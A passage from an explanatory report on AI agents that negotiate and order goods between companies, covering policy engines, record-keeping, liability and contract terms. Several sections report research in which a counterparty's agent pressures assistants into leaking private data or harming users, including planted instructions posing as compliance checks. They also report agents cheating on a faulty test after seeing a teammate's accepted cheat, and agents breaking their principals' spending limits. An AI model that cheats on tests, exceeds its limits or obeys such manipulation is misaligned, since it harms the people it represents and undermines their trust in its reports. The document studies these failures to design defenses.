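If ten rules each give 5%, the result is about 40%, so the engine may block a step that no single rule would have blocked. The formula treats the rules as independent, but several rules about the same data will often fail together, in which case 40% is too high. Kaptein and colleagues concede that the scores in current systems show how serious a concern is and aren't measured probabilities. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan work for Kyvvu, which is developing such an engine.

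The framework covers only one organization, which leaves out the hardest cases. Suppose Alder and Birch agree to keep the price per pump secret from everyone else. Birch's agent tells Cedar, the carrier, that the shipment contains 400 pumps, because Cedar has to load them. Alder's agent tells Cedar that the goods are worth €18,000, because Cedar needs a value for customs. Neither message contains the price, and neither company's engine has access to both numbers, but Cedar can divide the value by the quantity and get €45 per pump.

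*Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. A contractor asks a company's payroll agent for the highest salary in the research department, then asks the personnel agent who earns the most there. Ko and colleagues propose a filter that reads whole conversations instead of single messages. They acknowledge that, because each organization would run its own filter, harmless answers from separate organizations could still reveal a secret when combined. The remedy is to write cautious rules beforehand. For example, Alder could send the customs value to a separate customs broker instead of to Cedar.

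### Agents under pressure from a counterparty

Birch's agent can ask for a name and give a plausible reason, without breaking into Alder's systems. In *ConVerse*, Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi (2025) tested how well this works on assistants that were planning trips, buying homes or choosing insurance for a user. Each assistant could read the user's emails, calendar and financial records while it dealt with a service provider's agent. The provider's agent made 611 attempts to get private information and 253 to cause harm, such as persuading the assistant to buy unwanted extras or cancel the user's medical appointments.

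In travel planning, attempts to get private information succeeded 28% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 89% against GPT-5. Attempts to cause harm succeeded less often, from 2% of the time against Claude Haiku 3.5 to 55% against GPT-5. A model that resisted one kind of attack could still be vulnerable to the other. Claude Sonnet 4 complied with only 4% of the harmful requests but revealed information in 56% of the privacy attacks.

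Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more. The travel results only partly support this, because Claude Sonnet 4 completed nearly as much of its plans as GPT-5 (95% versus 97%) but leaked much less.

The assistants leaked most when the provider had a legitimate use for a general version of the information. A real estate agent may need to know that a family wants a guest room, but not that the wife's parents visit every month from Vancouver. Claude Sonnet 4 revealed such details in 94% of the insurance attacks that sought them, and it revealed even irrelevant information in 58%. Birch's request for a contact is similar, since the loading dock's number would be enough, but an agent may well give the manager's name.

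These models date from 2025 or earlier, and no outside engine checked their messages. A more determined attacker might also do better than the figures suggest. According to *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025), which uses the same benchmark to test a defense, the attacking agent is told to drop an attempt after a few turns if the assistant resists.

Liu tested 17 newer models with downloadable weights on 1,435 scenarios. In 48% of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, the agent at least once broke the limits or approval rules of the person it represented, or revealed their secrets, so reaching an agreement was poor evidence that the agent had followed its instructions. Sixteen of the 17 models revealed the person's limit more often than they broke it.

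The scenarios came from 205 situations. In each situation, the counterparty used seven tactics, one per scenario. Planted instructions did the most damage, raising the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points. In one case, a message posing as an automated compliance check asked for a passport number and home address, and Gemma-4-12B supplied both. False deadlines and invented legal limits had almost no effect. That is mildly reassuring for Alder, whose agent may be told that "the law requires" a seven-year retention period. But Liu ran the models with their reasoning turned off or set low, and the counterparty followed a script.

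Several projects aim to control what agents disclose. In *MNC* (2026), the application sets a "disclosure contract" for each exchange, and separate software enforces it. An agent that schedules a meeting would learn when people are free but not why they are busy. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses information-flow control, which restricts where private data may go, to protect against outsiders who manipulate an otherwise trustworthy agent. But *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that research institutions still lack a design that combines such protections across a whole workflow.

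### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent may also break a rule because it has seen another agent do so successfully. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong. To pass that test, an agent had to write code that its instructions prohibited. It could instead obey the instructions and report the fault. Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

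When agents worked alone, only 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left the cheats in the record, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated. Behavior varied greatly between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

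The 94% figure doesn't apply to Alder and Birch, because counterparties don't normally share a record of their work or try to pass the same test. In a situation closer to theirs, agents working alone saw a cheat with no author's name on it, and the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60. A counterparty that demonstrates a trick might therefore get some agents to copy it, but Vaid didn't test agents with different principals.

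Alder has more reason to worry about copying among its own agents. Suppose one of them types an invented name into Birch's contact field and Birch's form accepts it. If Alder's agents share a log of past orders, the others can see that the order succeeded and how it was done. Like Vaid's faulty test, Birch's form would reward the agent that breaks the rule.

Alder can reduce this risk by marking an order as successful only after checking how the agent completed it. It can also start each order with a fresh agent. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the difference was smaller, 39% against 32%. Correcting the log helps only partly, since a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96%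 to 68%. Deleting the entry might work better, but nobody has tested that, according to Vaid.

### Seven challenges for agents with separate owners

Ko and colleagues chose their seven challenges because each either arises only between organizations or gets much worse there. They say three do not occur in systems with a single owner: conflicting goals with no common authority, information that nobody can trace to its source, and secrets that an outsider pieces together from several answers.

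| Challenge | What separate owners add | Work since |
|---|---|---|
| Unvetted agents join a group | Birch can bring in Cedar's agent, which Alder has never checked | Microsoft proposes that trust should not pass along a chain without consent at both ends |
| Agents collude | Neither owner sees all the messages | Reid and colleagues recommend monitoring a whole marketplace for suspicious patterns |
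| Goals conflict | No manager has authority over both agents | Li and Shi and Liu measure how well agents stay loyal |
| Agents drift as they learn from one another | Each owner tests only its own agent | Vaid shows behavior spreading, but among models that don't retrain |
| Nobody can trace a source | Each owner keeps its own logs | Microsoft proposes records that refer to each other |
| An outsider combines several answers | Each owner may see only some of the answers | Kaptein and colleagues propose a shared record, but only within one organization |
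| Data must stay secret and still be provably genuine | An owner that can't read the data can't vouch for it | Reid and colleagues recommend proofs that confirm a claim without revealing the data behind it |

In 2025, Ko and colleagues judged that earlier research had partly covered collusion and confidentiality but not the other five problems. Researchers now have much better measurements of disloyalty and copied cheating. Most of the remedies in the table are still proposals. So are Ko and colleagues' own, which include trust scores that agents update as they work and hidden marks that identify who wrote a text.

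### When a limit changes during a negotiation

An engine can also enforce the wrong rule if its copy of the rules is out of date. Suppose Alder and Birch are negotiating over the pumps. On Monday, Alder's agent looks up its spending limit, which is €20,000. On Tuesday, Alder's finance department cuts the limit to €10,000. On Wednesday, the agent accepts Birch's price of €18,000 because it hasn't checked the limit since Monday. This example adapts Reid and colleagues' server purchase, with Alder as the buyer.

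Liu's test included similar changes. In 30% of the situations, the simulated person tightened the limit on the third turn. After that, 13% of the agreements that agents reached met the old limit but not the new one.

Microsoft's ADR 0008 treats changes differently depending on their direction:

- *A new restriction applies from the next call.* The organization raises the minimum version number of its published policy. If an agent calls with an older version, the software rejects the call until the agent has fetched the new policy.
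- *A relaxation can arrive late.* Agents may keep using their stored copy until it expires, which takes five minutes by default.
- *A running call finishes under the old rule.* If it outlasts the stored policy, the other side may refuse to continue until the agent checks again.

The reasoning is sound because an agent can do real damage before it learns of a new prohibition, whereas a delay in learning of a new permission wastes only a few minutes.

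As written, though, ADR 0008 wouldn't have stopped the €18,000 order. The version number belongs to the policy Birch publishes for its ordering tool, and Birch hasn't changed anything. The signed claims Alder's agent can attach to a call have no field for a spending limit. On Wednesday, the agent could confirm it had Birch's latest policy and then place an order that Alder no longer allowed.

Alder can apply the same principle to its own engine. If the engine looks up the current limit just before each message leaves, it will find the €10,000 limit on Wednesday and block the acceptance. Each message has to count as a separate call for this to work. If Alder treated the whole negotiation as one call that began on Monday, the old limit could still apply on Wednesday.

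An offer that Alder has already sent is harder to control. Suppose Alder's agent offered €18,000 on Tuesday morning, finance cut the limit at noon, and Birch accepted that afternoon. Alder's agent sends nothing after the cut, so its engine has no message to check. There are several ways to close this gap:

- Alder's agent can confirm the final agreement before it binds anyone, as in the Dataspace Protocol, and the engine can check the limit then.
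- Alder can let its offers expire after an hour, or have the engine withdraw open offers whenever a limit falls.
- Birch can ask Alder's server whether the agent's authority is still valid before it accepts.

If all of these fail, Alder may still have a cancellation period.

Microsoft's rule also requires software to recognize which changes are restrictions. That is easy for a spending limit but harder for some other rules. For example, if Birch extends its retention period from seven years to ten, the new rule is stricter about keeping accounts but looser about privacy. The safest approach is to treat every change as a restriction and check again, which requires one extra lookup.

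### What three safeguards cost

Reid and colleagues recommend three further safeguards, whose costs differ widely.

| Safeguard | Cost to set up | Cost per order | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate working context for each counterparty | Low | Very low | Doesn't protect secrets that the agent needs in every negotiation |
| Placeholders instead of personal data | Moderate | Very low | Misses names in free text and attachments |
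| Human approval above a threshold | Low | Several minutes of someone's time | Tired reviewers, split orders |

With a separate context, the agent that talks to Birch can't see or reveal a rival pump maker's offer. Alder loses some convenience, because no single agent can compare the suppliers while it negotiates. Ordinary software can compare their prices and delivery dates instead.

With placeholders, the model sees a label such as "CONTACT_1" instead of the name. Separate software inserts the real value when the message leaves, and only in fields where the recipient is allowed to have it. This is strong protection against the pressure that Gomaa and colleagues tested, since an agent can't reveal a name it doesn't have. Most of the effort goes into finding all the personal data. If the dock manager's name appears in an old email that the agent reads, the agent can still reveal it.

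Human approval is easy to introduce but takes more staff time as orders increase. If Alder places 10,000 orders a year and a buyer spends ten minutes on each, approval takes nearly 1,700 hours, or about one full-time job. If only the 500 largest orders need approval, it takes about 83 hours. With a threshold of €15,000, the pump order would have gone to a buyer on Wednesday, and the buyer could have noticed the new limit if the approval screen had displayed it.

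Approval comes too late to prevent some violations. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent may already have broken a rule in the steps leading up to a request. For example, by the time the buyer sees the €18,000 order, Birch may already have an employee's name. Alder should therefore use placeholders for personal data and ask its buyers to review only spending. The threshold should apply to the total that Alder's agents have ordered from Birch that month, since an agent could otherwise avoid review by splitting one large order into several small ones.

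## Keeping records, settling disputes and undoing mistakes

Some mistakes will get past any spending threshold. Suppose Alder's factory receives 400 pumps of the wrong model. Alder's log shows an order for model P20, while Birch's shows P30. Alder's agent may have sent the wrong number, Birch's agent may have misread the right one, or someone may have edited a log after the pumps arrived.

Even matching the two logs is hard. Alder records the order as task 7731, Birch records it as sale 204, and their systems' clocks differ by several minutes. If Alder's agent passed the job to a subagent that logged in as "Alder, purchasing", Birch's log doesn't show which program placed the order or who approved it. Nobody can then trace the order step by step from Birch's warehouse to the person at Alder who wanted the pumps, so the *attribution chain* is broken.

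### Records that refer to each other

Under ADR 0008, Microsoft's proposal for calls between organizations, each company would produce an *attestation*, a signed statement of what its agent did or received. *Content hashes*, short strings that software computes from a file, link these records. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of an order gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can create a different file with the same hash. A signature shows whose private key signed the file.

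For the pump order, the design would work like this:

1. Alder's agent creates an identifier for the exchange and includes it in the order.
2. Alder signs an attestation of what it sent, where, when and for what purpose.
3. Birch's software computes its own hash of the order it received, so it doesn't have to rely on Alder's identifier.
4. Birch signs an attestation of what arrived and what it did with it. This includes the hash of Alder's attestation.
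5. Each company stores its own attestation.

In a dispute, each company shows its attestation to an auditor, and neither has to show it to the other.

| What the auditor compares | What a match shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's attestation and the hash in Birch's | Alder's attestation came first and hasn't changed since | Whether it is true |
| The two companies' hashes of the order | Both companies had the same order | Whether Birch's agent understood it |
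| Each signature and that company's public key | Someone with the company's private key signed | Whether a thief had the key |

If the hashes of the order match, the auditor can ask either company for the order itself, check it against the hash and read the model number. If the hashes differ, one company has changed its copy or something altered the order on the way. Microsoft uses hashes rather than signatures for the links so that an auditor who has no reason to trust both companies' keys can still check the sequence of events.

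Under the proposal, though, Birch could replace its own attestation later without breaking any link. An auditor is meant to start with Alder's attestation and follow a reference to Birch's, but Alder signed its attestation before Birch's existed, so it can't contain the hash of Birch's. Alder can fix this by signing another attestation, with that hash in it, when Birch's reply arrives.

Attestations can also conflict with Alder's deletion rule. If an attestation contains the contact's name and Birch deletes it on day 91, the remaining file no longer matches its hash. The companies should use a placeholder such as "CONTACT_1" in attestations from the start.

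A valid attestation can be false. Suppose Birch signs a statement that it deleted the contact file on day 90. The auditor can verify that Birch made the statement, but not that the file is gone. Birch's agent could also copy the file somewhere without producing any attestation. The signed statement still helps Alder, because Birch can't easily deny making it if the name turns up later.

### Public logs and the EU AI Act

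Microsoft suggests that companies could also use a *transparency log*, a public list designed so that nobody can change or remove an entry unnoticed. Each company would publish only the hash of its attestation, the time and the signer's identity. Birch then couldn't write a new attestation after the dispute began and claim it was an old one. A competitor could count Birch's entries to estimate how many orders it receives, but Birch could avoid this by publishing one combined hash a day.

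Microsoft presents the log as a way to meet Article 12 of the EU AI Act, and says enforcement starts on August 2, 2026. That date comes from the original act. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in many cases until December 2027. The date was already in doubt when Microsoft wrote ADR 0008 in April 2026, and companies should check the amended timetable instead.

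Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically. It may not matter for the pump order, because an agent that buys pumps probably isn't high-risk and the article doesn't require two companies to link their logs. In ADR 0008, Microsoft lists the code for creating linked attestations as future work.

### Tracing longer chains

An order can pass through more than two organizations. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May to hold a session on tracing agents that act for users across several services and organizations. The IETF declined the request on July 6, but Flanagan reports that AUDIT got a session at the November meeting in San Francisco. Such sessions are for discussing whether a subject needs a working group, so any standard is still some way off.

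*Agent Auditing Architecture*, an individual IETF draft from May 2026, proposes a layer that joins the logs of separate systems. It would combine records of each interaction with references to attestations and receipts from transparency logs. An auditor could then reconstruct the whole chain from what the user wanted to what the agents did, including who authorized each step and any delegation that changed along the way. King and colleagues' framework for agent identity is also an individual draft, so neither should be read as the IETF's own position.

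A complete trail can reveal too much. Flanagan gives the example of someone who tells an agent to find a flight that suits their medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are hiding from their employer. No company involved needs all of this information, but the trail could let one of them piece it together. In Alder's case, a trail that started with the buyer's instructions could show Birch the most that Alder would pay. Birch should see only the steps next to its own, and only an auditor should have access to the full chain.

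### When an agent's order binds its principal

If the records show that Alder's agent ordered the P30 by mistake, Alder usually can't escape the contract by arguing that nobody at the company agreed to buy that model. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after the airline's chatbot gave the customer wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Ohio, like nearly every other US state, has adopted a uniform law under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms.

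The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024, takes the same approach. A model law is a template that countries can copy into their own law, and it binds nobody until they do. Under Article 5, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 attributes an agent's action according to whatever procedure the companies agreed on. If they didn't agree on one, it attributes the action to the person who used the system to carry it out, even if the result was unexpected.

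This matters when Alder rents its agent from a vendor. UNCITRAL's (2025) guide to the model law lists facts that help identify the user, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. On these facts, Alder would normally be the user, although it may still have a claim against the vendor. UNCITRAL also separates attribution from liability, so Article 7 attributes the order to Alder, while ordinary contract law determines what Alder owes and whether a mistake excuses it.

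Article 8, which countries can leave out, gives Alder a way to escape some mistakes. Birch can't rely on an action of Alder's agent if both of these conditions hold:

- Alder could not reasonably have expected the action.
- Birch knew, or should have known, that Alder didn't expect it.

If Alder has ordered 400 pumps every spring and its agent orders 4,000, Birch should probably suspect an error. But if the agent orders the wrong model, Alder has to pay, because Birch sells both models and has no reason to think that Alder wanted the other one.

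A Singapore case shows why the second condition matters. In 2017, a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine let a trading firm's software sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. Singapore's Court of Appeal held in 2020 that Quoine had broken its contract, partly because the trading firm's programmer hadn't known that anyone would mistakenly trade at such a price. Article 8 is easier to satisfy because it also covers what the other side *should* have known. But any agreement between the companies overrides it, and Quoine's terms made completed trades irreversible.

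There is little sign so far that countries have enacted the model law. A brochure from UNCITRAL (2026) on its work in 2025 lists six enactments of its model laws that year, but none of this one. The September 2026 status overview from UNCITRAL (2026) doesn't yet have a column for the law.

Mauritius came close in May, when its *Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* (Parliament of Mauritius, 2026) recognized contracts formed through "automated message systems". That phrase comes from UNCITRAL's 2005 convention on electronic communications, so the Act may draw on that older text. UNCITRAL (2026) has begun to merge its electronic commerce texts, including this model law, into one. The Commonwealth published a model law on digital trade in 2025 that builds on UNCITRAL's texts, but its members would have to enact that too.

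### Terms to agree on before the first order

Companies can put similar rules in a contract without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides terms for this purpose, drafted in a joint project of the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL. The May 2026 version is a working draft that the institute hasn't approved.

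The draft's three definitions of an "unexpected outcome" give different results when the €18,000 order goes through after Alder's finance department has cut the agent's limit to €10,000.

| An outcome is unexpected if it | 4,000 pumps instead of 400 | €18,000 order above the new limit |
|---|---|---|
| Falls outside the limits in the contract | Yes, if the contract caps orders at €20,000 | No, under the same cap |
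| Isn't one that the companies could reasonably expect | Probably | Probably not |
| Departs from the limits that the user set | Yes | Yes, if the contract lets Alder change its limit alone |

Under the last definition, Birch could lose a sale because of a limit it couldn't see. Birch should accept that definition only if it can check the limit with Alder's server before shipping.

The companies also have to decide what Alder must do to disown an order. In one version of the draft terms, Alder isn't bound by an unexpected outcome and doesn't have to give notice. Alder could then wait and disown the order only if pumps became cheaper. In another version, Alder remains bound unless it notifies Birch promptly. That is fairer, but the contract should state a number of hours instead of "promptly", which an agent might take to mean seconds and a purchasing manager might take to mean days.

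The contract should also define words such as "delivered", which could mean that Alder's dock has scanned the shipment.

The contract should state which records count as evidence and what happens if one is missing. For example, the companies could agree to rely on Alder's attestation if Birch can't produce its own. Each company would then have a reason to keep its records. It should keep them for at least as long as the other can sue, which is four years under Ohio law.

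A named manager at each company could first try to settle a dispute within two days. If they fail, the companies could go to *arbitration*, in which a private decision-maker both have accepted gives a binding ruling. Three arbitrators could cost more than the €18,000 order, so a single arbitrator working from documents would be more suitable.

Germany and the United States both belong to the New York Convention, under which courts enforce foreign arbitration rulings with few exceptions. In July 2026, UNCITRAL adopted a recommendation on how to apply the convention to rulings in electronic form. But arbitration binds only those who agreed to it. Cedar, the freight carrier, would have to agree to it separately, and Alder's employee could still complain to a data protection regulator.

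Both companies also need a plan for ongoing incidents. Reid and colleagues warn that some failures emerge between agents, where no single organization's controls can reach them. If the two agents start sending each other duplicate orders, each company should be able to stop all new orders without first proving whose agent is at fault. Each should also save its logs and have a contact available at any hour. If personal data has leaked, Alder generally has 72 hours from learning of it to notify the regulator under the GDPR, and may need Birch's records to describe what happened.

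### How long to allow for cancellation

A *cancellation period* lets a company withdraw from an order within a set time without having to prove a mistake. Agents that can close a deal in seconds are still useful when the seller waits for this period to end. Pumps from Ohio may spend weeks at sea, so waiting a day to pack them makes little difference, and the agents have saved hours of searching and haggling.

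Suppose one order in 200 contains a serious mistake that costs €4,000 to fix after shipping but nothing to fix on the first day. A one-day cancellation period would save up to €20 per order on average, or €10 if checks that day catch only half of the mistakes. The delay costs Birch about €2.50 in interest on an €18,000 order, so the period is worth having. It wouldn't be if Alder were losing thousands of euros an hour because its production line had stopped and needed a pump. The period saves nothing if nobody checks the orders, so Alder should have a person or separate software compare each day's orders with what its staff requested.

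A free right to cancel is easy to abuse. Alder's agent could order from five suppliers and cancel four of the orders by evening. A fee of 1%, or €180, would discourage this and still cost far less than returning the wrong pumps. The cancellation period should also end early if Birch has to start work it can't reverse, such as cutting custom parts, provided Birch warns Alder first.

Cancellation periods have to be compatible along a chain of agreements. If Alder can cancel until noon on Tuesday but Birch can cancel Cedar's truck only until Monday evening, Birch may have to pay for an empty truck. Birch should either negotiate a later deadline with Cedar or book the truck after Alder's cancellation period ends.

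### What a cancellation can't restore

After a cancellation, Alder can get its money back and Birch can get its pumps back, though someone has to pay the freight. Neither can take back information it has disclosed, even if Birch attests that it has deleted the contact's name. If Alder's agent revealed that it would accept payment in 45 days, Birch will still know that in the next negotiation. The contract can set compensation for a leak, but the money would normally go to Alder, not to the employee whose number was leaked.

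Sending the name later can prevent some of this harm. If Alder allows its agent to send a name, the agent should wait until the cancellation period is over. Until then, the order may still be cancelled, and Birch doesn't need a contact for the truck because it hasn't booked one yet.
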